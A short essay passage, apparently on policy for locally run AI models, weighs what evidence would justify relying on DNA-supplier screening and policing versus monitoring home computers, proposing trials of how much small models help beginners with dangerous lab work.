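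People who want to rely on penalties and checks outside the home would have to show that DNA suppliers reject disguised orders from private customers as well as from universities. They would need trials, repeated as models improve, showing that models small enough for home computers give beginners little help with the most dangerous laboratory work. They would also have to show that police can identify a reasonable share of hackers without a host's records.

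Supporters of monitoring would have to measure its false alarms on ordinary computers and show that it catches serious offenders whom suppliers, informants and normal investigations would miss. They would also need legal limits that a future government couldn't easily remove. Researchers could repeat the test of DNA suppliers within months, but evidence for monitoring would be harder to collect, because a fair trial of the software would need to include people who were trying to avoid it, and they wouldn't volunteer.
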